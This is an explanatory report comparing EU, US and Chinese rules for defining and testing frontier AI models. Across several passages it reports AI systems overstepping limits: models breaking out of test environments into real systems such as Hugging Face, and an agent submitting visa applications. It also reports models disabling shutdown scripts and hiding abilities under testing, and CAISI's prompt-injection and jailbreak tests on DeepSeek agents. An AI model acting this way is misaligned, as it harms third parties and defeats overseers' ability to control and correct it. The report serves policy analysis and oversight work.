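The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose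 firm represents developers, notes that those with systemic-risk models also received questions about their safety duties.

After the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without these or outside experts, it would have to rely largely on the developers' own results to decide whether a concern was substantiated.

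In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

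The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not penalised either company, and confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

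Any case will probably depend on the Act's exemption for research. The incidents happened during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this approach, because the risks that developers must assess include those arising from a model's development. The duty to notify before training ends also suggests that the drafters intended supervision to begin before release, although notifying a regulator about a model is much less demanding than making its tests safe.

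If the lawyers are right, the compute threshold would lose much of its advantage, because the Commission would learn early that a powerful model was coming but could do little about the tests in which that model might first cause harm.

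## How does the United States decide which models are dangerous?

In 2023 the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land reports. His administration later chose a secret test of what models can do instead of a compute threshold.

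The test comes from the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. The order creates a label for AI models, "covered frontier model", based only on whether their cyber capabilities reach a certain level. A model that could help a novice produce a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, although the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have thresholds for biology.

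### The classified benchmark and the 30 days

The order gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's result without seeing the test.

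The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

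The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government can have it from 1 September. If the public release follows on 15 October, a bank among the partners has two weeks to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals can use the same model. The order sets no minimum time between partner access and public release, although this period helps defenders the most.

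Developers may decline all of this, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The agency can test a model already on sale without asking the developer, though it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to the August framework

The White House turned towards testing because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that the model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, this sped up the administration's work on AI security. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government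 constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper.

Officials intervened before the voluntary system was ready. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals, because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both and made changes to address the objections. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, some of whom officials approved one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Five Democratic senators then wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

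These interventions cast doubt on whether the arrangement is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Semafor in nearly the same words. Unlike an ordinary licensing law, however, it has no published criteria that a company could cite when officials turn it down.

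The administration finished the framework at the start of August and kept the text private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms, citing several sources briefed on White House meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

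In September Axios quoted a source who summarised the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". Companies had commented on a draft, but they could not photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they were working largely from memory. Memory is a poor basis for compliance because companies that remember the text differently may submit different kinds of models, and a company that missed the meeting has no memory of the final version to rely on.

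The review also comes late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This spares the agencies from testing versions that will soon change, but a developer may use a model internally for months before release. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach. Fortune (2026) observes that many proposals for regulation overlook internal use, and that the limits on employees' access would at least affect it, though only during the 30 days.

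### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. The exclusion makes little practical difference for Chinese models, because a Chinese company has no reason to seek the American government's goodwill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released in July, came close to the leading American systems in some fields at a fraction of the price. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's series of models.

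Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall every copy once the developer publishes the model's parameters. Yet under the American rule, a developer with a dangerous model could avoid the review by making the model available for anyone to download.

Some developers of open models do not welcome the exemption. They told Fortune that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Their worry is plausible, because a hospital may treat a federal review as a safety certificate even if the reviewers only measured how well the model could hack.

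### One agency sets the test and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. The order explicitly gives the director only the decision on the threshold, while a developer asks "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. Still, the agency that runs the test will usually make the final decision on the result.

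Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 85%, but the testers have set up ten tasks so badly that no model can solve them. A model that solves the other 40 scores 80% and passes as harmless. If the benchmark is secret, the NSA has to catch this error without help from outside researchers, who would probably notice if every model failed the same ten tasks on a public benchmark.

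There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret besides the risk of helping attackers. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay just under the threshold. Revealing the tasks would also give foreign governments an idea of what the NSA can do.

None of these reasons applies to the definition in the framework or to the choice of trusted partners. Publishing a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and employ a security team would reveal nothing about hacking. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to publish such criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. Without published criteria, a company left off the list cannot tell whether it failed a requirement or lacked connections.

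For the benchmark, she proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their staff could see classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would help with technical errors but less with political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with their centres.

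The secrecy is also awkward for foreign companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a non-American developer would have to hand its model to an American intelligence agency for a classified evaluation, which could raise security concerns in its own country. The public can usually comment on federal standards but had no chance to comment on these criteria. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official, and its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

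### What CAISI tests in public

NIST tests models itself and publishes some of the results. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute there, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that by October 2026 it was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI cannot stop a model's release, and NIST has only a consulting role under Executive Order 14409.

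CAISI's best-known work concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

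The safety results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In another test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528 answered 94% of the plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

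The agent test matters to any business that wants a model to handle its email. The jailbreak test is less useful for judging the risk from determined criminals, because they can download an open model, whether OpenAI's gpt-oss or one of DeepSeek's, and retrain it to stop refusing. The choice of models also somewhat favoured the American side, because R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August.

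CAISI also tested political content, as the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 1% against 4% and 20% against 80% are both fourfold differences. The test was also one-sided, because it did not measure how often models repeated misleading claims by the American government. As in China's standard for generative AI, a government's political concerns determine what counts as a defect.

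Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The testing body will struggle to persuade foreign buyers that it is neutral when the secretary who oversees it draws such conclusions. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so researchers anywhere can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, though not the NSA's tests.

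CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Based on nine benchmarks, it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own results suggested. Some of the benchmarks were unpublished. This makes the result more credible, because developers cannot train their models for those tests, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking the result for mistakes.

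In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. This would include an agent that breaks into another company's server to find the answers to a test, but not one that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because the agencies treat that agent as instructed. A fairly weak model, well below the NSA's threshold, can still cause an incident because the definition depends on what the model does, not how capable it is.

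### What the states require

California and New York have published their definitions of dangerous models, while the federal government does not publish its own. Both states start from the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the revoked federal order and impose their main duties only on large companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
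| Revenue limit for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
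| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In California, developers below the revenue limit must still publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, among other duties. Those above it must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The computing threshold is high enough that a model can be close to the frontier and still fall outside both laws. Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took only about a thirtieth of that computation.

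The fines are small compared with the EU's, which rise with a company's turnover. Bad publicity may be the stronger penalty, because journalists, customers and plaintiffs can quote a company's own published framework if the company breaks it.

Two other Californian bills from 2025 concern who checks AI companies. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Both bills address a weakness of SB 53, which relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

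### The dispute over federal override

The administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list excessively burdensome state laws. The order also raised the possibility of using federal grants to pressure the states. But an executive order cannot overturn a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

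Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules would waste money that could go to safety research. OpenAI wants Congress to replace the state laws with a national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposes that California, New York and Illinois (through its bill SB 315) first pass similar laws. Congress would then adopt the rules those states already shared. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could advance enormously in the years Congress needs to pass a law.

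The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much they differ. California and New York share a compute threshold and a revenue limit, so a company can largely write one framework for both and plan its reporting around New York's 72-hour deadline, with the 24-hour rule for emergencies. This overlap weakens the argument for a federal override for now, but the argument would be stronger if other states chose different thresholds or required their own tests.

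The November 2026 elections made it less likely that the federal government will override state AI laws without setting strong rules of its own. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they took full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A strict federal law is also uncertain, because Trump can veto it and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to overturn a veto.

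### Self-regulation and the White House Accord

Some officials and companies prefer a body that the industry would help run. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a similar plan. Such a body could pay for scarce experts and change a test faster than Congress can change a law. But FINRA has power because most brokers must belong to it to do business. An AI body with voluntary membership could only expel a developer, which would keep selling its models.

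The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. It has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". He signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. The companies agreed to prevent their systems from hacking others and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems operate as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

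On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

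The Force warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, but it did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting. Its charter proposes examining whether reporting should become a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A later president could dissolve the Force as easily as Trump created it, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

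The Accord's first deadlines were set on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not enter, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

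Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. Judging whether the company's minimum standards are any good is harder, because each company can set its own and the Accord contains no capability threshold to compare them with.

The day before that meeting, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA handled a possible danger in much the same way. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography protecting digital communications. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies did not name the affected systems, so a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption had to rely on their word.

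## How does China define and grade AI risk?

In China, a company's main legal duty begins when it offers a model to the public. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have covered services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot. The provider must pass a security assessment and register the service before release, regardless of how much computation went into the model. It must also show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

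The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it broadly. A stolen model, a robot that injures a worker and a text calling for the overthrow of the state can all be *anquan* problems. This helps explain why political content and physical danger appear in the same documents.

### The regulator, the committee and the ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, issued the Interim Measures and supervises registration. The standards committee TC260 writes the technical requirements. It formally belongs to the national Standardization Administration, but the Cyberspace Administration guides its work on AI. The Cyberspace Administration's own data and technology centre helped draft version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from the state news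 agency Xinhua (新华网). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence over AI policy through yearly updates to the framework.

Other authorities have other priorities. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises a magazine article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks. The first was political security, with deepfakes and mass-produced rumours as examples. The second was cyberattacks, for which Chen named Claude Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5. In October 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. VOA notes that their guidelines leave the detailed standards and enforcement to government agencies.

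### One chatbot's route to approval

A company that wants to launch a general chatbot in China can find the tests in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose is to support registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

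Before collecting training data, the company samples each source and rejects any source where more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection and then filters all the data. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.

Next, the company builds three banks of test questions and tries them on the model.

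| What the questions test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

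The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

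The company must write at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums come to 400 questions on socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else, or 1,130 in all. The company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

The limit on refusals stops a developer from having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The bank of questions that the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that refuses 20 of the 300 sampled questions fails, even if each refusal avoided a forbidden statement. The developer therefore has to train it to discuss sensitive subjects in acceptable terms, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

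The pass rate is an average over all the risks, so a model can score well overall while doing very badly on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism and a model gives harmful answers to all 50 but to no others, it scores 97.5%. An average works reasonably well for common faults of similar seriousness, such as insults, but badly for rare and severe ones, because a single correct answer about making a pathogen could do more damage than a hundred offensive jokes. The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, although a catch-all for other illegal content could cover requests for help with them.

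The company then submits its assessment to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which checks it before passing it to the national office. An approved service receives a filing number that it must display. After launch, the company must update its question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week. It must also repeat the assessment after important changes to the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new versions.

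### Three versions of the Governance Framework

The dangers missing from the chatbot test appear in a framework that TC260 has updated every September. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) aimed to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers on preventing AI risks. It dealt mainly with flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. It already warned that AI could spread knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI.

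Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, added risks to society such as job losses and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see the framework as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content.

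TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses its additions mostly on agents, AI systems that plan tasks and carry them out with tools. It describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real external systems to improve their scores. The last description fits the Hugging Face breach two months earlier. The framework also adds separate risk categories for agents, for robots, and for cyberattacks that an agent starts by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

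Version 3.0 lists weaknesses in both open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Both points are correct, but criticising closed models also suits China, whose leading developers publish many of their models. The politics are more obvious in the section on supply chains, where TC260 counts other countries' export controls as an AI security risk. A ban on chip sales may slow Chinese developers, but it doesn't make their models more dangerous.

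The Framework grades risk by the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 has five risk levels, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean column in OhmyNews. A model that suggests recipes to a few hundred people would rank low, while the same model approving payments for a bank with millions of customers would rank much higher. This approach helps a bank decide how many checks it needs, but it is less useful to the developer of an open model, who cannot know in advance what people will do with it.

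An appendix also sets out practical rules for agents. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. For example, a refund agent could look up orders freely but would need a person's signature before paying out a large sum. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other departments had already issued a separate policy that also proposes grading agents by risk. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* treats it as a policy document that shows where regulation is heading.

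The Framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that it offers guidance but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also expects companies that follow it to win customers' trust. Parts of it may become binding later, because TC260 bases its standards on the Framework and the regulator can rely on those standards when reviewing a service.

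China still lacks regular testing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said the country urgently needed routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His admission is more credible because the report quoting him, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), otherwise presents the new version of the framework favourably.

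### Red lines and company promises

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework came from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two limits for each catastrophic risk it covers, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a "yellow line" should strengthen its safeguards and oversight before going further. Crossing a "red line" can mean restricting further development or release.

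One biological red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework suggests using benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench to see how close a model is to that line. Both consist of written questions, so they mainly measure knowledge, as the American companies' tests do. The framework is voluntary and is meant as an example for developers to adopt.

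Chinese developers have made broader promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to test models before and after release, including with red teams, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A July 2025 update also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The testing pledge does not specify which results would stop a release.

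Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026 and found published results for only about 31 (3.6%), according to VOA. That count leaves out tests that companies kept private. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the findings. Unpublished tests may still make a model safer, but regulators, customers and rivals cannot learn from them.

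### Defining the frontier without a number

In November 2026 a committee of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for computation or parameter count. The definition covers agents, robots and groups of cooperating agents as well as the models inside them. Its boundary shifts with a system's tools and permissions, so a modest model with access to a company's payment system could deserve more attention than a stronger one that can only chat.

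Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project. Zeng and ten others from Chinese institutions formed the writing group. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and several Western experts, among them the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The report leaves out military uses. It also disclaims any official status, so it is evidence of what prominent Chinese researchers think rather than of what the government will require.

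The definition avoids the main fault of the EU's compute threshold, which is that efficient models can fall below it. However, a company cannot tell from the definition whether a particular model is covered, and a regulator would find it hard to enforce. The paper seems to recognise that safety duties need something firmer. For dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and for capability thresholds to be set in advance, but it does not say who should choose those thresholds.

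### The Chinese definition beside the European and American ones

China's binding rules, the EU's AI Act and the US federal framework pick out different systems.

| | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system in | A public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
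| Main concern | Illegal and harmful content | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Cyberattacks |
| Check before release | Compulsory assessment and filing | Compulsory risk assessment by the developer | Voluntary government testing |
| Political content | Central | No general test of political loyalty | Outside the cyber threshold, though CAISI has tested for Chinese propaganda |

A small Chinese company that trains a weak chatbot with 10²² FLOP would have to go through the whole filing procedure. In Europe the same model would fall well below the systemic-risk threshold, and the American government would have no reason to examine it. But China's chatbot tests would not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, like the one that breached Hugging Face, because the standard applies to services for the public. The EU does require developers to notify it of such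 a model if the computation is large enough.

The standard also may not cover some open-weight models. It defines a provider as someone who offers a service through a chat window or a programming interface. Read literally, this excludes a developer that only publishes a model's parameters for others to run, although most large Chinese developers also run chatbots and have to register those. A foreign user can download an open-weight model and remove the behaviour that helped it get approved in China, so that approval is weak evidence of how the model will behave abroad.

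The Chinese definition also groups political content with physical danger. A government can regard both as national security issues, as Chen does, but each requires different tests and experts.

### Does China already have the rules that Western reformers want?

The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China has already built an extensive framework for regulating AI risks, and much of this is true. Since 2023, China has required a check before release, as many Western reformers want, whereas the American government relies on voluntary testing. A Chinese regulator can also refuse to register a service, while California mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans.

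China has also prepared for AI accidents. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's guidelines for generative AI emergencies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do before, during and after an incident. These plans could limit the damage from a dangerous model, regardless of why the authorities regulate chatbots.

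Critics argue that the system chiefly serves censorship. The question banks partly support them, because the political group receives more questions per risk than privacy or commercial offences. But that group also includes terrorism and pornography, and discrimination gets more required questions in total than the political group does. The same standard also protects Chinese users from chatbots that leak personal data or give false medical advice. Calling the whole system censorship ignores these protections, though a company must still meet the political requirements to get approval for a public chatbot.

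The evidence better supports the complaint that China rarely tests for catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current measures mainly address content and ordinary security problems. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that China's system for evaluating catastrophic risks was newer and less mature than the American one, and that incidents in China may go unreported. Some relevant testing does take place. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk. It was concerned partly about how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. Concordia AI, which monitors 47 frontier models from around the world, warned in July 2026 that these models could find software flaws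 on their own, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). But the chatbot standard does not make approval depend on tests like these.

China therefore already has the compulsory procedure that many reformers want, but applies it mostly to risks that are not catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies with capability thresholds. China's pass rates suggest that its regulators are willing to set numerical limits. A useful test for biological or cyber dangers would need its own limit, so that good answers about discrimination could not offset a dangerous one. The test would also have to apply before a company uses a model internally or publishes its parameters. The current chatbot rules take effect later.

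## Who writes Europe's AI standards?

China sets its pass rates for chatbots in a national standard that anyone can read. In the EU, the AI Act leaves most such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the texts in confidence.

JTC 21 mainly writes standards for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as screening job applicants or judging who should get a loan. For now, the code of practice takes the place of standards for frontier models, but the Commission could later ask JTC 21 to write those too.

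### From request to Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It began with a request that the Commission finalised in May 2023, a year before the Act became law. Such a request sets deadlines and lists the legal requirements that the standards must cover. This one listed ten areas, and the Commission amended it in 2025 to include the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

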